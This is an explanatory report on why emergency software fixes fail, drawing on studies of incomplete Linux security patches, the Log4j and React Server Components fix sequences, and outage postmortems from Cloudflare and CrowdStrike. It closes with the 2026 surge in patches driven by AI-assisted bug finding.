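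Suppose a team makes 100 releases in a month, of which 8 fail and 12 are emergency fixes. Its change failure rate is 8 per cent and its rework rate is 12 per cent. These rates don't show how many of the 8 failures were emergency fixes, which is needed to compare the risk of emergency fixes with that of planned releases.

DORA's 2025 research does link speed with instability in one setting, AI-assisted development. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI tools helped teams deliver more changes, but often with less stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as amplifying the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

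The same caution applies to any finding that teams that release quickly have fewer failures. A well-run team may manage both because it has thorough automated tests. A struggling team that copied the pace without the tests would probably not get the same result.

### Evidence from research on time pressure

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies reported that people under time pressure were more productive but produced lower-quality work. The research includes both case studies and experiments. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same task and vary only the time allowed, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. This makes the time-pressure research the best available evidence that haste itself does harm.

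Research on time pressure may not apply directly to emergencies. Kuutila and colleagues found that time pressure usually comes from mistakes in estimating costs, for example when a project needs more work than planned. A developer on such a project may have to finish a whole feature under months of pressure, whereas an engineer in an emergency may have to change ten lines in an evening while customers complain. She has less code to get wrong, but also less chance to sleep on the problem or ask a colleague who knows the code. Most studies agree on the direction of the effect, but we can't infer from that how large it would be for her.

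### Which conditions raise the risk

Patch size has the clearest link with regressions of the conditions that can accompany an emergency. It was the only measure that differed significantly between faulty and clean patches in all three Firefox channels. Shorter fixes did no better in Woo and colleagues' data. Both results could be right, because a long patch gives a developer more chances to introduce a new fault, but a patch may also be short because the developer overlooked part of the old one.

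Reasonable evidence also supports complex code as a risk. The Firefox differences were small, but they fit with the high failure rate that Yin and colleagues found for concurrency bugs. The case against skipping tests is good too, because researchers identified specific regressions that more testing might have caught. But they made that judgement in hindsight, and it covered fewer than a third of the cases.

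The evidence on unfamiliar code is weaker, because Yin and colleagues did not report how many good fixes came from developers new to the files. The Mozilla studies counted all of a developer's earlier commits, which measures general experience rather than knowledge of a particular file.

None of these studies measured the effect of making the same emergency fix more quickly. Speed and the other conditions don't always go together. An engineer who restores last week's version of the shop in five minutes writes no new code. If she instead spends all night rewriting the checkout alone, she ends up with a large, unreviewed patch in the shop's most complicated code.

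## What mistakes do people make when they write a fix?

Developers who write a bad fix usually treat a symptom instead of the cause, repair a fault in one place but miss it in another, or introduce a new error. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified these mistakes in 26 failed security fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Eleven left part of the original flaw open, and the other 15 repaired it wrongly or introduced a new one. Most of the fixes were small. On average, a fix changed two or three files and added about 33 lines.

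### Treating the symptom

An *assertion* is a line of code that checks a condition the programmer believes is always true, and stops the program if it is false. The Linux code for the SCTP network protocol contained an assertion that a program could trigger, crashing the system. To fix this flaw (CVE-2017-5986), developers removed the assertion.

The assertion had been guarding against a real problem. Suppose a program has two threads, which are tasks that run at the same time. Thread A has data to send over a connection, but the outgoing queue is full. A unlocks its socket (the program's end of the connection) and sleeps until there is room. Meanwhile, thread B moves the connection to a different socket. When A wakes up, the connection no longer belongs to the socket A was using, so the assertion fails.

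After the original fix, A gave up when this happened, but it didn't lock the socket again first, so the next piece of code unlocked a socket that was already unlocked. The Linux kernel's *sctp* commit, which contains the correction, credits Ben Hutchings with noticing this. The developers then found a worse bug. If A had opened the connection only to send this one message, it would also free the connection's memory while B's socket was still using it. The system could later free the same memory again, which is called a *double free*. Attackers can sometimes use a double free to take control of a machine.

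In the correction, the developers stopped B from moving a connection while another thread is asleep waiting for it, which prevents the mismatch. Liu and colleagues say that teams who have treated a symptom usually have to undo the original fix and write a different one, as happened here. The correction then has to reach everyone who installed the faulty fix. In April 2017, Bonaccorso (2017) reported that Linux 4.9 had the faulty fix but not the correction, although two older versions already had the correction.

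### Missing the same fault nearby

On Linux, every file has an owner and a group. If a program file's setgid bit is set, the program runs with the group's permissions, whoever starts it. To prevent abuse, Linux is meant to clear the bit when someone outside the group changes the file's permissions. The ordinary command for changing permissions did clear it, but setting an access control list, a more detailed list of who may use the file, did not. A file's owner could therefore change its permissions this way and still run it with the permissions of a group they weren't in.

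Developers understood this flaw (CVE-2016-7097) correctly, and their *posix_acl* commit to the Linux kernel made the access-list route remove the mark too. But Linux supports many filesystems, which are systems for organising files, and some have their own code for access lists. The developers corrected several but missed tmpfs, which keeps temporary files in memory. The same flaw remained there and received its own number, CVE-2017-5551.

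Running one test on every filesystem would have revealed the omission. Zheng (2017, *tmpfs*), who wrote the correction, named an automated test that fails on tmpfs without it. A reviewer, Jan Kara, then asked whether one of the correction's error checks was reversed.

Liu and colleagues recommend looking for the same fault in similar functions, other filesystems, other types of processor and other versions of the software. They used a program to search the fixes for 1,615 Linux flaws for those that repeated the same edit in many places. They then looked by hand for places the developers had missed, and found two failures that were not among the 26. One of these shows how a complete fix can become incomplete as software grows. Developers had fixed a memory flaw for a dozen types of processor in 2017, but the next year, developers added support for another type by reusing existing code and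 left out the fix.

### Adding a new error

A program can ask Linux to transfer data to or from several pieces of memory in one request, which lists the address and length of each piece. A piece with a length of zero could crash the system (CVE-2010-4163), so developers added a check for empty pieces.

The code already went through the list to find out whether any piece was *unaligned*, meaning that it started at an address the hardware could not use directly. One unaligned piece was enough to settle that question, so the code stopped as soon as it found one. With the new check, it took these steps:

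1. Look at the next piece in the list.
2. If the piece is unaligned, make a note of this and stop going through the list.
3. If the piece is empty, reject the whole request.

The fix is the third step, which comes too late. If the first piece is unaligned and the second is empty, the code stops at step 2 and never reaches the empty piece. The correction moved the check for empty pieces ahead of the check for unaligned ones. A test of the original fix with one empty, aligned piece would have passed.

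Some of these errors are tiny. While fixing another flaw, a developer meant to clear two spare fields in a block of data but cleared the same one twice. The other field could leak whatever had been in memory before, and nobody corrected the mistake for 1,564 days. Most of the 26 fixes were corrected after 50 to 200 days.

### What 26 cases can show

Liu and colleagues found their cases by searching 17 bug trackers and security databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", so they missed any failure that nobody had described in those terms. The search missed one of the two failures that their program found, an incomplete fix in some television-receiver drivers that developers had quietly corrected without requesting a new CVE number. The sample is also much smaller than the thousands of faulty Linux fixes that Wu and colleagues counted, although those included fixes for ordinary bugs.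 The search terms were also unreliable, since the fix with the misplaced check is publicly described as "incomplete" but was "incorrect" by the researchers' definitions.

Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 26 fixes had each cause, so the study shows that these mistakes happen but not how common each one is. Most of the examples they describe are new errors inside the fix. The categories also overlap, since removing the SCTP assertion treated a symptom and created a new flaw. The researchers, who finished their work in August 2022, did not examine whether the developers had been in a hurry.

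### A larger sample

In a much larger study, *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) collected 25,113 catalogued flaws with open-source fixes and found that 1,646 had more than one patch. Three researchers classified each of these by hand. The shares below add up to more than 100 per cent because some flaws belong in several categories.

| Why the flaw had several patches | Flaws | Share of the 1,646 |
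|---|---|---|
| Developers had to patch several versions or projects | 830 | 50.4% |
| The original fix was incomplete | 641 | 38.9% |
| Developers updated documentation or tests separately | 128 | 7.8% |
| The original fix introduced a new bug | 119 | 7.2% |
| Developers patched several places in one version separately | 30 | 1.8% |
| Developers released a workaround, then a full fix | 16 | 1.0% |

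About half of the flaws needed several patches because developers maintained several versions of the software, which is not a mistake. Between 39 and 46 per cent of the flaws had a defective fix, depending on how many of the incomplete fixes also introduced a bug.

One of the incomplete fixes was for XFS, a Linux filesystem. To limit the number of entries in a list, developers rejected any number above a maximum. But the program stored the number in a form that could be negative, so it read some very large values as negative numbers, which passed the check. Developers corrected the fix 18 days later. Another fix introduced a new bug. It called a function that returned zero or more if a device name was valid, but the developer thought only zero meant valid, so the fix rejected most valid names.

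Incomplete fixes outnumber bug-introducing ones by more than five to one in this sample, but Li and Paxson found a much smaller gap. The difference is probably because Qi and colleagues looked only at patches listed under the same CVE number, and a security hole opened by a fix often gets its own number, as it did after the SCTP fix. Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the original patch had introduced a new security hole, and they note that the rules had begun to emphasise separate numbers more at about that time. The 7.2 per cent figure is therefore probably too low.

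The timings matter more for emergencies. Developers finished the whole series of patches within a day for 336 (65 per cent) of the 518 incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues give timings. This suggests that many of the cases that Li and Paxson's 24-hour rule excluded may have been failures that somebody caught quickly.

Founders, core developers or early project members wrote almost all the fixes that introduced new security flaws. The Firefox studies found a similar pattern. This may be because senior developers write most security fixes. Qi and colleagues do not compare these developers with the people who wrote successful fixes. They also list pressure to respond quickly as a cause of repeated patching, but do not measure its effect.

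### Can tools tell when a flaw is closed?

Automated tools have done badly at this task. Qi and colleagues tested seven AI models built or trained to recognise vulnerable code. They gave each model code from before and after the final patch, and asked which still contained a flaw. Every model was right less than half the time, while a program that called everything vulnerable would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

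The CodeBERT model detected only 10 per cent of the code that was still vulnerable, because it classified almost everything as safe. Another model, Devign, detected 63 per cent but also wrongly flagged about two thirds of the code that developers had fully repaired. A patch usually changes only a few lines, and the models often produced the same result for a function before the fix, after the incomplete fix and after the complete one.

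The researchers also tested two tools that search for copies of a known flaw. Given the first patch, FIRE found 52 per cent of the other vulnerable places and ReDebug found 17 per cent. FIRE's developers had reported 90 per cent in an easier test. Qi and colleagues left out large language models, which might have been trained on the answers.

### Log4j, December 2021

Log4j is a free component that records, or logs, what a Java program does, and thousands of other software packages include it. Its *lookups* feature replaced specially marked instructions in log messages with values that it looked up. Log4j could use a system called JNDI to fetch a value from another computer, and that value could include code that Log4j would run. If an online shop logged everything customers searched for, an attacker could type such an instruction into the search box and make the shop's server download and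 run a malicious program.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an engineer at Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw privately on 24 November. Log4j's developers, volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, added a fix to the code on 5 December. On 9 December they learned that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese social network WeChat, and then that attacks had begun. They released the fix the next day, earlier than planned. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* records three more releases in less than three weeks after that.

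| Date | Release | Hole it was meant to close | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | 2.15.0 | Text in a log message could make Log4j run an attacker's code | Turned off lookups in messages and limited JNDI to the same machine, both by default |
| 13 December | 2.16.0 | An attacker's text could still reach a lookup through the logging configuration | Removed lookups in messages and turned off JNDI by default |
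| 18 December | 2.17.0 | A lookup that referred to itself could crash the program | Stopped following lookups nested inside other data |
| 28 December | 2.17.1 | Someone who could edit the configuration could make Log4j run remote code | Restricted the database feature that allowed this |

The developers who wrote Log4j 2.15.0 seem to have assumed that an attacker's text could reach a dangerous lookup only through a log message. But a company can configure Log4j to add other information to each log line, such as the customer's login name. If an attacker put an instruction in the login name, Log4j still carried it out in some configurations. The developers also relied on limiting connections to the same machine, but researchers found ways around it.

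The Log4j developers at first underestimated the remaining hole. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*, they described it as a way to crash a program and rated its severity at 3.7 out of 10. They raised the rating to 9.0 after researchers showed that attackers could run code through it.

The same assumption undermined some of the temporary advice. Log4j's developers told users who could not upgrade to turn off lookups in messages, but later withdrew the advice because text could reach a lookup by other routes. Deleting the JNDI lookup code was cruder but worked better against remote code execution, because it did not depend on finding every route. It still left users exposed to other misuse of lookups.

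The leak rushed the release more than the fix itself, which the developers had added to the code four days earlier. But they may have missed a chance to find the remaining hole, because outsiders had less time to test the fix before everyone needed it. The repeated releases also burdened users. The board describes "patching fatigue" among the people defending computer systems, and reports that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from Log4j flaws.

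### React Server Components, December 2025

React is a widely used tool for building web pages, and one part of it, React Server Components, runs on a website's server. In early December 2025, its developers patched a flaw in that part that let attackers run their own code on the server. The flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, had the maximum severity score of 10, and attackers exploited it, according to The Hacker News (2025). The patch stopped that attack, but researchers trying to get around it found two more flaws in the same software. One let an attacker hang a server by sending a request that put it into an endless loop, and the other exposed some of the website's source code.

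The developers' notice, React (2025), gives most of the dates:

- **3–4 December:** Researchers report the two flaws.
- **7–10 December:** The developers write fixes and check them.
- **11 December:** They publish the fixes. The same day, a researcher reports another way to hang the server, and the developers find that their fix missed a case. They publish a second set of versions.
- **26 January 2026:** The developers disclose more ways to hang or crash the server. The second set of December versions, which they had described as safe, is also vulnerable, so they publish a third.
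- **April 2026:** GitLab's *CVE-2026-23869* (2026) describes a request that can keep the January versions busy for up to a minute.
- **May 2026:** NIST's *CVE-2026-23870* (2026) lists another flaw of this type, which affects the versions that followed in April.

When the developers fixed React2Shell, they blocked the route to running code but left other weaknesses in how the server handled requests. When they fixed the endless loop, they assumed that only certain kinds of data could cause it. According to Vercel's *React Server Components security update*, the original fix did not cover every type of data a request could contain. This is the same mistake as overlooking tmpfs. The April and May flaws may be separate faults rather than leftovers from incomplete fixes.

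The React developers argue that follow-up discoveries are common after a critical flaw, as with Log4j, and are usually "a sign of a healthy response cycle". This fairly explains how people found the two extra flaws, because publishing an important patch attracts researchers to the code around it. It is a weaker defence of the incomplete fix, which users had to replace almost immediately even though the developers had spent about three days checking it. Other companies also had to act quickly, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, caused an outage while trying to protect React users.

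### Attackers return to patched flaws

Project Zero, a security research team at Google, has counted how often attackers benefit from these mistakes. It studies *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker releases a fix. Stone (2022) found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Four of the 18 were variants of zero-days from 2021.

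In the newest count available, more than 40 per cent of the 41 zero-days in 2022 were variants, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. The figure for 2020 was 25 per cent, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend. These percentages are the share of detected attacks that used a variant, not the share of fixes that failed. Attackers also deliberately look for variants; Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, writes that they "take the path of least resistance".

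Stone describes familiar causes. In Windows and Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, developers had blocked the route used in a sample attack but left the underlying fault, so attackers reached it by another route. On the iPhone, developers had checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small, much like the mistake in XFS. A flaw in Google's Pixel phones matched one in another part of Linux.

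Some good fixes also fail because somebody later undoes them. Stone traced the history of a flaw in the Safari browser, which developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Developers often edit code that contains a security fix. *Unveiling the Characteristics and Impact of Security Patch Evolution* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the fixes for 1,046 flaws in ten large projects. For 81 per cent of the flaws, developers later changed the repaired code or code closely connected to it, and for 30 per cent they did so within 90 days. Usually the person who changed the code had not written the fix and might not have known what it was for. Most of these edits were probably harmless, but a permanent test that repeats the original attack would catch the ones that reopen the flaw.

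Stone accepts that protecting users quickly can conflict with making a fix complete. She recommends, among other checks, showing the planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who already knows how the attack works and can look for a way round the fix before release.

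## Why can a small fix bring down a whole service?

A small fix can bring down a whole service if it reaches every server at once and makes old code do something it has never done. This happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were protecting customers from attacks on React. Cloudflare's servers pass visitors' requests on to websites and block attacks. About 20 per cent of websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025).

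### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Before Cloudflare's firewall can inspect the data in a request, it has to hold that data in an area of memory called a buffer. Some React websites accept requests larger than the buffer was. Cloudflare (2025) describes what its engineers did about this:

1. They began to enlarge the buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the default limit in Next.js, a popular tool for building React websites. They released this change gradually.
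2. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger buffer. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.
3. They turned it off through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which sends a change to every server within seconds and has no stages.
4. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles requests, turning off the tool triggered a bug. The servers began returning error pages instead of websites.

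The engineers turned off the tool at 08:47 UTC, and the failure reached its full extent a minute later. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50. The engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was normal again at 09:12. The outage affected only customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

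The engineers released the urgent change in stages, but they released the harmless-looking change, which turned off the test tool, all at once. The tool didn't need to be off within seconds. They could have tried that change on a few servers first without making React users any less protected.

The bug was in how the proxy handled its kill switch. Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". A rule with the action "execute" runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used one to run its test rules. When the engineers applied the kill switch to that rule, the proxy correctly skipped it. But when the proxy later collected the results, it read the action "execute" and looked for the other set's results. These didn't exist because those rules had not run, so the program stopped with an error. The online shop's telephone check crashed for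 much the same reason when it tried to read the first character of an empty field.

The programmer who wrote that code had assumed that every "execute" rule would run. The error went unnoticed for many years because Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on a rule of that type. On 5 December, the engineers followed a written procedure for using the switch. Cloudflare had used the switch on other types of rule in several earlier incidents, but that did not show that the procedure was safe for an "execute" rule.

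Most of the outage passed between the alerts at 08:50 and the reversal at 09:11. Cloudflare says its engineers identified the problem shortly after making the change. Cloudflare's later post *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed. Once they could reverse the change, the reversal took effect everywhere in about a minute, so a fast channel is also valuable for undoing a mistake.

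### The outage on 18 November

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage less than three weeks before. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a routine change to database permissions. Cloudflare used the database to build a file listing the traits that its bot detection model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a program. After the change, a query returned many traits twice, and the file grew from about 60 entries to more than the 200 the proxy could load. The file went to every server, and the newer version of the proxy crashed when it tried to read it.

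A new file went out every five minutes. At first only part of the database had the change, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers suspected an attack. Gergely, in *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*, reckons that they took about two and a half hours to find the cause, and lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify and X among the services affected. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. (*Code Orange* gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes.)

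As service returned, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the dashboard customers use to control their settings, and engineers had to add capacity.

After the November outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and that it would add more global kill switches. Cloudflare also told hundreds of customers that it planned to stop single updates from causing widespread damage. The company believes this work would have helped prevent the December outage, but it had not finished it by then. Its engineers could still send a change to every server at once, even if the change was not urgent.

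Programming language was not the deciding factor either. Cloudflare points out that its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have the bug that caused the December outage, and that languages like Rust prevent errors of that type. But in November the Rust proxy crashed because a programmer had written it to stop if the file failed to load. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

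### What Cloudflare changed afterwards

After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. On 19 December it announced a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small, which took priority over all other work. According to *Code Orange*, new software already went first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If something looked wrong, the system automatically restored the old version. Configuration changes skipped all of this. Cloudflare planned to put them through the same stages, noting that near-instant deployment was useful but "rarely necessary". It also planned to make programs cope better with bad input and to make emergency access easier, and aimed to finish by the end of March 2026.

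Cloudflare's Code Orange programme contributed to an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer asked. As part of Code Orange, engineers automated this risky job. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new software was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selects them blank. The server treated the blank as no restriction and returned every block, and the software began deleting them all.

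Cloudflare's tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not a program making changes on its own. The code had been ready for two weeks before it went live, so this was not a last-minute change. The program withdrew the blocks gradually, so an engineer could stop it after about 1,100 of 4,306, roughly a quarter. Restoring them took much longer because the program had also erased some customers' settings, and the planned system for quickly returning to a known good state was not ready. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, though their timeline shows about five hours between the start and end of the impact.

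Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, argues that such gaps are unavoidable, because safety work takes time and the risk remains until it is finished. This is true, but the February outage shows that the work can also add risks, because it requires many changes to the systems it is meant to protect. Cloudflare reports another incident during the programme, in January, when an error in an automated routing configuration caused a router in Miami to announce routes it should not have.

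Cloudflare declared the programme complete in spring 2026, slightly behind schedule. Cloudflare describes these main results:

- **Staged configuration:** A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and reverses bad changes automatically. It covers most internal changes, but not all.
- **Bad input:** If a program cannot read a new configuration, it keeps using the old one. If it has no old one, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which is safer for that product.
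- **Emergency access:** Staff have backup ways to reach 18 important internal services. More than 200 of them practised using these on 7 April.
- **Coding rules:** An AI reviewer checks all code against a list of mandatory rules, including one against the Rust command that caused the November crash.

Cloudflare says this work would have avoided the November and December outages. That is plausible, because the company designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, but it is only weak evidence that they will handle new ones. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) lists a partial outage in 20 locations on 4 November 2026 but gives no cause.

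### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known failure of this type came from a routine update, not a repair. CrowdStrike makes security software called Falcon, which includes a program, or sensor, that runs on each customer's computer and looks for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, 2026). CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says the company released the update "as part of regular operations".

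CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor, which contained new code and, according to CrowdStrike (2024), went through extensive testing and then a staged rollout that began on the company's own computers. It also sent out *Rapid Response Content*, which the existing sensor used to detect new attacks. CrowdStrike treated this content as data, not code, and delivered it through a faster channel with no staged rollout.

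CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Each detection rule could check 21 pieces of information, but by mistake the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every early rule had a *wildcard* in the last position, meaning that any value would match, so the sensor never tried to read the missing piece.

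On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked for a specific value in the 21st item of a list. The list had only 20 items, so the Falcon sensor tried to read memory past the end of it. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the entire computer.

Three safeguards failed to catch the mistake. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last position. The program that checked new rules before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 items. Several earlier updates of the same kind had worked, which must have made this one look safe, but none of them had used the missing item.

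A staged rollout would probably have limited the crash to a small number of computers. The sensor failed the next time Windows reported one program communicating with another, so the first computers to get the update would have shown the problem quickly. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages, with a waiting period after each stage, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

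The company immediately restricted what new rules could contain, so that they could not trigger the error. It took more time over the lasting repair, a check to stop the sensor reading past the end of the list. It added the check on 25 July and planned to make it available for all affected versions by 9 August. About 99 per cent of sensors were already back online by 29 July.

### Small changes and old mistakes

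In all these cases, the change that started the outage exposed a mistaken assumption already in a program, and often the change itself was not a mistake.

| Outage | Change that started it | Assumption that failed | How the change spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A detection rule that checked a 21st item | The sensor supplies 21 items | To customers' computers, without stages |
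| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database permission, which enlarged a file | The file never has more than 200 entries | File sent to every server |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A kill switch for a test tool | Every "execute" rule has run | To every server within seconds |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Automatic deletion of unwanted addresses | A blank setting means no restriction | One address block after another |

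CrowdStrike had released its faulty code five months before the outage, and Cloudflare's kill-switch bug was years old, so studies of rushed coding would not have counted either case as a failed emergency fix. In both cases, the quick step was releasing a change, through a channel that let it skip checks that new code had to pass.

Such channels usually exist for a good reason, such as a security company's need to respond quickly to new attacks. But a new setting can make a program run instructions it has never run before, or run them on data it has never received. Changing a setting still looks safer than changing code, because it doesn't alter the program.

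### How many outages begin with a change?

Between a third and two thirds of outages in the available samples began when somebody changed something. The largest sample, Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, covers thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New code triggered 37 per cent of the outages and new configuration triggered 31 per cent, for a total of 68 per cent. The eight listed triggers add up to exactly 100 per cent, so Google may have left out rarer ones, which would make the true share for changes slightly lower.

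The share was smaller in *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020), which studied 30 incidents in detail. Half came from interviews with eight engineers and half from published reports. Ten began with new code or configuration, including one where a team accidentally installed year-old settings. Three more began with maintenance or another change to the underlying infrastructure. Eleven happened because the system had outgrown some limit, and six because hardware or supporting software failed.

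The two results are not directly comparable. Google's sample comes from a single company, while Sillito and Kutomi chose public reports detailed enough to analyse, and their interviewees tended to remember unusual incidents. Sillito and Kutomi also note that some of their incidents fit more than one category, because a deployment can push a system over its limit.

Configuration bugs may be especially common in severe outages. *Reading postmortems*, an essay based on published accounts, concludes that they, rather than code bugs, are the most common cause of such outages.

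The essay is based on accounts that companies chose to publish, so this is an informed impression, not a measured rate. Engineers have known about the danger for a long time. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a company whose engineers summed up the lesson of one outage as "configuration is code". Configuration changes kept causing incidents there even though the engineers had fixed the specific faults.

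These figures do not mean that a typical change is dangerous. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes in a month. Two of them cause outages, and a disk failure causes a third. Changes caused two thirds of the outages, but only 0.2 per cent of changes caused an outage. Like DORA's rates, the figures also don't separate emergency changes from planned ones.

### How often does the response make an outage worse?

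There is no good estimate of how often an emergency response makes an outage worse. Published accounts usually cover what caused an incident and what ended it, but include few details about what people tried in between. Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 reports to find 15 that suited their study.

Their examples show that it does happen, often without anyone making a decision. At least four of the 15 published incidents involved an automatic response that failed or did harm:

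- Programs kept retrying failed requests to an overloaded database, which added to the load until it shut down.
- After a brief network fault, software rearranged a group of databases in a way that other programs could not use. Service suffered for more than 24 hours.
- A backup database failed to take over from the main one because of a defect that the team already knew about.
- Software failed to remove a faulty machine from a group.

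People make such mistakes too. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores code for developers, deleted a database directory while trying to restart the copying of data between servers.

Seven of the incidents in Sillito and Kutomi's interviews began with a deployment. Teams deployed a new fix in three of them, as often as they returned to an earlier version, and added database capacity in the seventh. In cloud services that run generative AI, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers ended 15.2 per cent of incidents with a rollback and 13.0 per cent by correcting the configuration, which included turning features on or off and raising limits such as timeouts. These measures are quick and useful, but they also change a live system, so they can fail for the same reasons as the changes that start outages.

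*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined 1,302 tasks and 2,203 code reviews from 2015 to 2025 at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Many of the changes made after incidents were to configuration. Staff gave post-incident work high priority but did not, on average, finish it faster than other work, perhaps partly because it required more investigation. Cloudflare's unfinished safeguards were therefore not unusual.

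### Emergency controls need testing too

A busy website may run its ordinary code millions of times a day, so people soon notice most of its faults. A kill switch or a backup database may run only a few times a year, each time in different circumstances, and when it fails, it fails during an emergency.

A few tests can find some of these failures. Cloudflare lists four actions for a firewall rule (block, log, skip and execute) and had two versions of its proxy. Eight tests would have covered the kill switch for every combination of action and proxy version, and one of them would have failed. But no team can test everything, and Sillito and Kutomi found that tests often miss faults that appear only when several rare conditions coincide. The December outage, for example, required an old proxy, a particular set of rules and a kill switch on an unusual action.

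A short trial on real traffic can catch problems that tests miss. At Meta, every change to code or configuration must pass automatic health checks as it rolls out. KL and colleagues explain that the system compares machines that have the change with similar machines that don't. If errors rise on both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a surge in visitors. If they rise only on the changed machines, the system usually restores the previous version.

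Suppose Cloudflare had turned off its test tool on 1 per cent of its servers and reversed the change after five minutes. If the affected customers were spread evenly, about 0.28 per cent of traffic would have failed for five minutes, instead of 28 per cent for 25 minutes, making the total harm 500 times smaller. The trial would have revealed the fault only if it included customers with the vulnerable combination of proxy and rules.

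Checks can also block or delay an urgent fix. A false alarm stops a good change, and engineers who see too many false alarms begin to ignore them or ask to remove the check. Meta cut its false-alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent in a year, partly by letting teams try out new checks on 30 days of past data. Meta cannot make every check quick, because some faults appear only after hours of traffic. A five-minute trial would miss those faults, but it has a good chance of catching a change that immediately makes servers crash or return errors.

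## Has AI-driven bug finding made rushed patching more dangerous?

AI-driven bug finding has probably increased the total number of failed patches, because companies now have far more flaws to fix. Nobody has shown that the average patch has become riskier. In November 2026, patching apparently took down an internal network at the US National Security Agency, but the evidence that patching caused the other large outages that week is weaker.

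### How many more patches are there?

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that Microsoft fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 in October 2026, roughly eight times as many. In November 2026 it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys, quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The November multiple is larger because Microsoft fixed only about 60 flaws in November 2025.

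AI seems to be the main reason for the increase. A language model can read through old code and point out likely flaws faster and more cheaply than a person can. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of these flaws were presumably in the code already, but attackers have similar tools, so companies can no longer count on a flaw staying hidden.

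Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that people find. According to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, 100,000 CVEs had been published in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about one in 73. The true number is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, and it may grow if attackers take up flaws they have so far ignored. Even so, a company that treats every new flaw as an emergency will rush many patches that could have waited, which is why federal rules tell US agencies which flaws to patch first.

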